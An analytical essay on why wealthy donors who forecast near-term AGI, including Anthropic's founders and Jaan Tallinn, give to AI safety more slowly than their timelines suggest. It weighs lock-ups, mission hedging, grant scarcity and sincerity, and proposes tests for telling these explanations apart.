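Donors with volatile fortunes should give as fast as they can if their wealth is legitimate. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares and gives $100 million to a research lab, and then the shares lose 90% of their value. The lab keeps its $100 million, while the donor's remaining $900 million falls to $90 million. If she had waited, her whole fortune would have fallen to $100 million, and the same gift would have taken all of it.

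A donor's payout rate doesn't show whether they had the right to give the money, and giving stolen money faster doesn't do the good that giving legitimate money faster can. Its owners can claim it back, perhaps after the lab that received it has hired staff, and they lose whatever they can't recover. If Bankman-Fried had reached his $1 billion ceiling, more charities would have faced claims, and FTX's customers might have had to wait longer for their money.

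Only the point about volatility applies to the Anthropic founders, because there is no sign of fraud behind their wealth. At the low on 24 November, their pledge was worth $43 billion less than at the first trade five days earlier. A founder who wants to protect the money for charity has a strong reason to sell some shares as soon as the lock-up allows.

The opposite risk is selling too early. If the founders had sold 80% of their shares in January 2026 and given away the proceeds, charities would have received about $21 billion instead of shares worth $112 billion in November. But a founder can give shares to a charity without selling them. Moskovitz and Tuna did this with their Anthropic stake in early 2025, so the later rise in its value went to a nonprofit. An early transfer makes the promise hard to revoke and lets the charity benefit if the shares rise, but it doesn't fund any research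 until the charity sells.

AI safety funding would still depend heavily on the share prices of AI companies. Stan describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is less worrying if AI progress stalls, as Amodei thought it might, because the shares would probably fall but AGI would also be further away and the need for money less urgent. But a crash caused by something else, such as high interest rates or a lost lawsuit, could leave safety groups short of money while the danger stayed the same. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

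| Donor | AGI timeline | Promise | Deadline | Money paid, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January 2026: "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years, "very strong chance" in the next few | 80% of his wealth | None | No distribution under the pledge by late November 2026; earlier personal gifts unpublished |
| Anthropic's other six founders | Amodei's forecast doesn't speak for them | 80% of their wealth; about $112 billion for all seven at the offer price | None | No distribution under the pledge by late November 2026; one founder's gift to Trump Accounts expected soon |
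| FTX Future Fund | September 2022: 20% by 2043, 60% by 2100 | At least $100 million, possibly up to $1 billion | End of 2022 | About $160 million committed; some never paid, some returned to the bankruptcy estate |

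## Judging why giving is slower or faster than a timeline suggests

A donor who expects AGI soon but gives slowly may have several reasons at once, most of them compatible with believing the forecast. We can tell the reasons apart only where they predict different behaviour. For example, a donor who is waiting for a lock-up to end should give much more once it does, while one who can't find good projects will probably keep giving at the same pace even with more cash available.

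### Uncertainty about the date

Jaan Tallinn gave uncertainty as his first reason for having "no plan". Dickens's method of splitting the money shows that uncertainty can justify a slow schedule for only part of a fortune.

Uncertainty explains more of the gap between a donor's timeline and her pace of giving if she thinks money does more good in some futures than in others. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* calls the amount of good money does in a scenario its "leverage" and argues that donors should consider it along with the scenario's probability. Suppose a donor sees a 40% chance that AGI comes within five years and a 60% chance that it comes later. She may think a dollar does four times as much good if AGI comes later, because the young researchers she funds will have become influential by then. If she divides her money in proportion to probability times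 leverage, she puts 14% of it on a five-year schedule. If she instead thinks a dollar does four times as much good when AGI comes early, because hardly anybody else is preparing for that, she puts 73% on that schedule.

A donor who gives slowly because she is unsure when AGI will arrive should speed up when early dates become more likely and slow down if AI progress stalls. If her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2031 rises from 10% to 40% and her payout rate stays the same, something else was probably holding her back. A donor who responds to every piece of news by saying that timelines are uncertain isn't using her timeline to set her pace.

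### Shares the donor can't sell

Tallinn has called illiquidity, the difficulty of turning shares into cash, a big constraint on his philanthropy. He has also admitted that investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds doesn't work too well if timelines are very short. His explanation is easier to believe because he was conceding a weakness in his own strategy.

*My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) describes a small case in which a donor's shares became saleable. The writer sold some of his OpenAI equity for the first time and gave about $360,000 of his own money, which brought his donations for the year to more than ten times those of any earlier year. We would expect such a jump if being unable to sell shares had limited his giving. But it was also the first year he put serious time into choosing grants, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from having the cash.

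Donors can partly get round a lock-up. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay in favour of faster giving, suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against their future gifts. It also recommends donor swaps. For example, a malaria donor with cash could fund an AI safety group today if an AI safety donor with locked shares promises to fund malaria work later. Both methods have problems. Lock-up agreements often forbid borrowing against the shares, and a borrower has to repay even if the shares crash. Still, a billionaire who expected AGI within three years would have good reason to look into both.

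Some locked-up shareholders already have cash. Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million shares in Anthropic's offering for about $280 million, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. He will presumably owe tax on the sale, and it is too early to expect grants. If none of that money has reached a charity by late 2027, the lock-up won't explain the delay.

Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after two early selling windows, most Anthropic employees must also set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance, then wait at least 30 days, or 60 in many cases. This can delay a grant by a couple of months, but not by years.

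### Too few good grants

Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, said in an Associated Press story carried by WFTV that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Tallinn has made a similar point about his own money.

Suppose AI safety groups use $1 billion a year, and a second billion would do half as much good per dollar. A donor who expects to find better grants later might hold back the second billion. But if AGI is about to make her money worthless, doing half as much good is better than doing none. A shortage of good grants therefore justifies waiting only if she expects to find better ones while her money is still useful, whether before or after AGI.

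Tallinn's remark that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money was "contested" and the grants its evaluators left unfunded are both evidence against a shortage of good grants. But Tallinn has also pointed out that the S-process has no hard cut-off, so some applicant always just misses out on funding, however large the budget. An estimate of how much good the next $10 million would have done would be more informative. If the last dollar funded scored 6 out of 10, an average score of 5 for the next $10 million would mean that good grants were still available when the money ran out, while an average of 1 would mean that the good grants had already been funded.

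*We need unhobbled donors* mainly blames funders for slow giving. Good projects often wait three to six months for a decision, and funders tend to invite applications even though the people best able to start something new usually already have jobs. The essay also mentions a report that the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, holds several hundred million dollars but paid out about $30 million in 2025. At that rate, $300 million would last ten years, although the institute campaigns on the urgency of AI risk.

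A donor who gives slowly because good projects are scarce should be paying people to find founders and start new groups, as Coefficient Giving has begun to do. Scarcity is a much less convincing explanation if the donor just waits for applications.

### Too little attention

Moskovitz has said that attention and reputation limit him more than money does. A donor who is short of time should welcome anyone competent who will choose grants for her, but one who fears for her reputation will want to keep control of the grants, as Moskovitz did in 2024.

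Judging by Coefficient's recent growth, neither limit keeps a donor's total giving small for long. Limited attention is an especially weak explanation for Tallinn, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators do most of the reading for him.

### Other causes

In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, WFTV reports. That money can't fund AI safety, so giving to other causes can explain why a donor's AI safety grants are small, but not why her total giving is small.

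If this explanation is right, the donor should be giving quickly overall, with a modest share going to AI. A donor who gives away 1% of her fortune a year and says other causes need the rest should be able to say when those causes will get it.

### Holding AI shares to give more later

Tallinn describes his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that his giving rises with his wealth, and that his money is needed more in futures where AI advances faster. AI shares should also rise most in those futures. Holding assets that gain value when the donor's chosen problem gets worse is called mission hedging.

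A hypothetical donor owns $1 billion of AI shares and thinks two futures are equally likely. In one, AGI arrives in four years and her shares rise tenfold within three years. In the other, AGI takes twenty years and her shares lose half their value within three years.

| Plan | Money to give if AGI comes early | Money to give if AGI comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything now | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
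| Sell half now and half in three years | $5.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Sell everything in three years | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $5.25 billion |

On average, waiting gives her more than five times as much money. But if AGI comes early, she will have $10 billion and only one year in which to use it. Her grantees will need to hire people and finish their research in that time. Say that a dollar given in the last year does a fraction f of the good that a dollar would do today. In today's dollars, waiting is then worth:

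0.5 × $10 billion × f + 0.5 × $0.5 billion

Waiting and selling now are equally good when f, the share of her $10 billion that AI safety groups could use before AGI arrives, is 15%. If they could use only $1 billion, f would be 10% and waiting would be worth $0.75 billion, so she should sell now. If they could use half the money, waiting would be worth $2.75 billion, so she should wait.

Tallinn's point that money is needed more when AI advances quickly makes only a small difference here. If the donor thinks all money matters three times as much when AGI comes early, the break-even value of f falls from 15% to about 12%. It matters far more whether late money is usable, because f would be zero if AGI arrived while her shares were still locked up.

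A tenfold rise is plausible. Anthropic's first investors paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share in 2021, so at the offer price their shares had gained more than 300-fold. But few investors could have identified Anthropic in advance, and Dickens concluded in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022) that donors would usually do better with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money.

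His main reason was that AI shares follow AI progress only loosely. He put the correlation at 0.3 at best, where 1 means they move in step and 0 means they are unrelated. He also tried a model in which wealth grows until AGI arrives, and found no reasonable assumptions under which the hedge was better. He warned that he had little justification for his formulas for how useful money would be. Hardly any companies worked only on AI at the time, so his correlations may be less accurate for Anthropic. He also considered AI shares only as a hedge, and an investor may have other reasons to expect high returns from them.

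*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that AI shares may even hedge the wrong way, because they could be worth most if AGI goes smoothly and crash if it goes badly, when safety groups would urgently need money. A crash caused by stalled AI progress would be less worrying, but a donor can't know in advance which kind of crash she will face.

A donor who holds AI shares as a strategy needs a rule for selling them, preferably one she wrote down before the price moved. She might decide to sell a third of them once her median date for AGI is five years away. Without a rule, she can always find a reason to wait for a higher price. If she thinks AGI is probably three years away and still holds every share she could sell, she must believe either that last-minute grants work well or that money will be useful after AGI.

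### Whether money stays useful after AGI

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will be useful after AGI because, once AI can do people's work, anyone with enough money can buy computing power instead of hiring staff. The writer later said that the essay wasn't meant as advice about saving.

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, advise large donors to spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold. During the explosion, donors could also pay for AI systems to research defences against engineered diseases or study how AI systems reach their decisions. Charities could then grow faster than they can recruit people.

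MacAskill and Davidson also note that during a long wait, other donors' new money might crowd out a donor's own, and the donor's values might change. They suggest handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill also worries that learning to spend large sums well may take real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* says a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, recommends 30–50%. It argues that a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding, but that if she waits until her money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI wealth will have grown tenfold too. Manifund expects $100 billion a year to become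 available from those donors at today's prices, so her $10 billion would compete with $1 trillion a year. The $100 billion is at the top of Ransohoff's range, but even with Ransohoff's lower figure of $37 billion, the donor would provide under 3% of the total.

Manifund also says organisations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust. It objects that waiting until AI is more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe sounds like letting AI take over.

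MacAskill partly agrees about timing, since he thinks the best grants today may be those that help donors spend well later. The deeper disagreement is about what donors should try to achieve. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Contra MacAskill* explained that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others. If so, steering towards the best of them may be worth more than preventing extinction, and donors may be better able to do that during the intelligence explosion. This defence of waiting doesn't fit Tallinn well, because his warnings are mostly about extinction.

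Tallinn would have to give faster to meet even MacAskill's 5%. If he intends to give away his whole $17 billion, 5% by the end of 2029 is $850 million, or about $280 million a year, more than five times what he gave in 2024. At their estimated 2026 pace, Moskovitz and Tuna would give away about 20% of their fortune in the three years to the end of 2029, which is four times MacAskill's figure but less than Manifund recommends.

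In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single fund trying to make AGI go well. They found that it should usually spend 5–35% of its capital a year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. They got the highest rate by assuming a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. A commenter on the paper noticed that the heaviest spending in the model's results began after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to distrust the model. The toy model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that leftover capital has value after AGI, which is probably part of the reason its recommended rate is only 5% a year.

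*We need unhobbled donors* argues for giving quickly on practical grounds, because political opportunities close, new researchers need time before they can do useful work, and new foundations will be slow. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has committed $25 billion without saying when it will spend it. The writer is confident that donors should give sooner but less sure how much sooner.

Patient philanthropy originally had no AGI deadline. The economist Philip Trammell proposed investing money and giving it away much later, perhaps after a century or more. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people now and letting them invest it at 7% a year, which would leave them with almost $9 trillion after a century. But they could already invest their money this way if they wanted to, and most people with urgent needs would rather spend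 it, so a donor who waits is deciding for them that the money should be invested.

*Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* treats AI timelines as the crux, and would favor the effective altruism community spending less now if AGI were unlikely to arrive this century. A donor who expects AGI in the 2030s therefore can't rely on the traditional case for patience and needs MacAskill's more specific claim that her money will still do good during or after AGI's arrival.

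### Displacing careless investors

Tallinn also bought Anthropic shares to "displace money that doesn't care", as he told Semafor in 2023, and to gain some influence over the company. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead of taking one himself.

At the time, he was glad to see a company focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race. When Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, he concluded that "Plan A failed".

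Critics say that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments in Anthropic contributed to the AI race. They argue that its founders might have found it harder to get started without the two men's support, especially if the whole AI safety community had refused to back them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

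Tallinn replies that the founders could have raised just as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thinks they chose investors like him to limit the profit motive's influence on their early strategy. He admits that having well-known safety donors as investors may have helped them recruit. He also accepts that the criticism is fair if we judge the policy by what would happen if everyone in his position followed it.

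His two arguments partly conflict. If Anthropic didn't need his money, he probably did little to speed up the race, but the founders also had less reason to listen to him. He may still have had some influence because they wanted investors who shared their concerns. The failed letter suggests his influence was limited, although we don't know what he achieved in private.

Neither argument explains why he would keep the shares once he can sell them. A comment on *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage* distinguishes venture investors, who give a company new money, from people who buy listed shares, who usually pay the previous owner. Tallinn can't displace another investor in the 2021 round by holding his shares in 2028. His stake also gives him little formal say, because the founders control a majority of the votes.

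Friends and colleagues cited by ERR say Tallinn believes he can do the most good by investing in AI companies and spending the returns on nonprofits that support AI safety. This defence of investing depends on him spending the money in time. If his investments sped up the AI race even slightly and the profits arrive too late to use, investing may have done more harm than good.

### Doubts about sincerity

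A harsher explanation is that the donor doesn't act on the timeline she states. She may have picked it up from her friends and never used it to make a decision. Or she may talk about urgency because it persuades politicians, journalists or other donors.

Fortune (2026) reports that sceptics think AI companies stress the danger partly to make their products seem all-powerful, and a donor who owns AI shares could have the same motive. But a donor can want to persuade people and also believe the message. Tallinn has spent the year travelling to warn entrepreneurs and policymakers about AI, which we would also expect from someone who was frightened. He told Karnofsky and Amodei about his fears in 2011, ten years before he bought Anthropic shares, so he can't have invented them to promote the company. Moskovitz and Tuna gave their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, so they have little to gain personally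 from hype about the company.

Slow giving doesn't establish either of the harsher explanations, because a sincere donor may also give slowly. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a donor ignores her stated timeline. While her shares are locked up, she would give slowly with 95% probability if she ignored it and 80% if she acted on it, so seeing her give slowly should raise our estimate only to 54%. After the lock-up ends, the two probabilities might be 90% and 30%. Starting again from 50%, a year of slow giving would then raise the estimate to 75%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why slow giving is stronger evidence in some years than in others.

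Fast giving doesn't prove sincerity either. A donor may want a tax deduction, a better reputation or the pleasure of seeing the results. She could rush money to a group that praises her company. The FTX Future Fund gave quickly while publishing a long timeline. Fast giving is better evidence of sincerity if the donor said beforehand what would make her give faster, and then gave faster when it happened.

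### How to test the explanations

It is best to collect the evidence before the donor can sell, because explanations are easy to adjust afterwards.

1. Ask for a dated forecast with probabilities and a definition of AGI. Also ask whether the donor expects money to be useful after AGI, and in which futures she thinks it does the most good.
2. Ask for a schedule of when she can sell each large holding, including any chances to sell that she has turned down. American law requires directors, senior officers and owners of more than 10% of a listed company to report their trades, so Amodei's sales will be public. Tallinn probably doesn't have to report his, and somebody would need to ask him.
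3. Request a list of grants by payment date and final recipient, with transfers to foundations and donor-advised funds shown separately.
4. Ask her grantmakers what they would have funded with twice the budget, and how good they thought those grants were.
5. Ask for any written rule about when she will sell, borrow or speed up.

The year after the lock-up is the most useful one to watch. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares for 365 days. For them, and probably for Tallinn, that year runs from November 2027 to November 2028. A large percentage increase in giving won't be enough by itself, because it could still be a small share of a donor's wealth. If Tallinn gave ten times what he gave in 2024, he would give about $510 million, or 3% of a $17 billion fortune.

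| What the donor does in that year | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Sells shares and pays out several times as much in grants | The lock-up was the main obstacle |
| Sells shares, keeps much of the cash, and pays people to find founders and start new groups | Too few good grants |
| Gives large budgets to other grantmakers | Too little attention |
| Gives quickly, but mostly outside AI safety | Other causes have a stronger claim |
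| Gives faster after moving her forecast earlier, or slower after moving it later | Uncertainty was affecting her pace |
| Keeps the shares but follows a selling rule she wrote beforehand | Holding AI shares is a real strategy |
| Commits the money to a foundation with instructions for spending it during or after the arrival of AGI | She expects money to stay useful |
| Keeps the shares, gives at the old pace and offers a new reason for waiting | Her stated timeline isn't guiding her giving |
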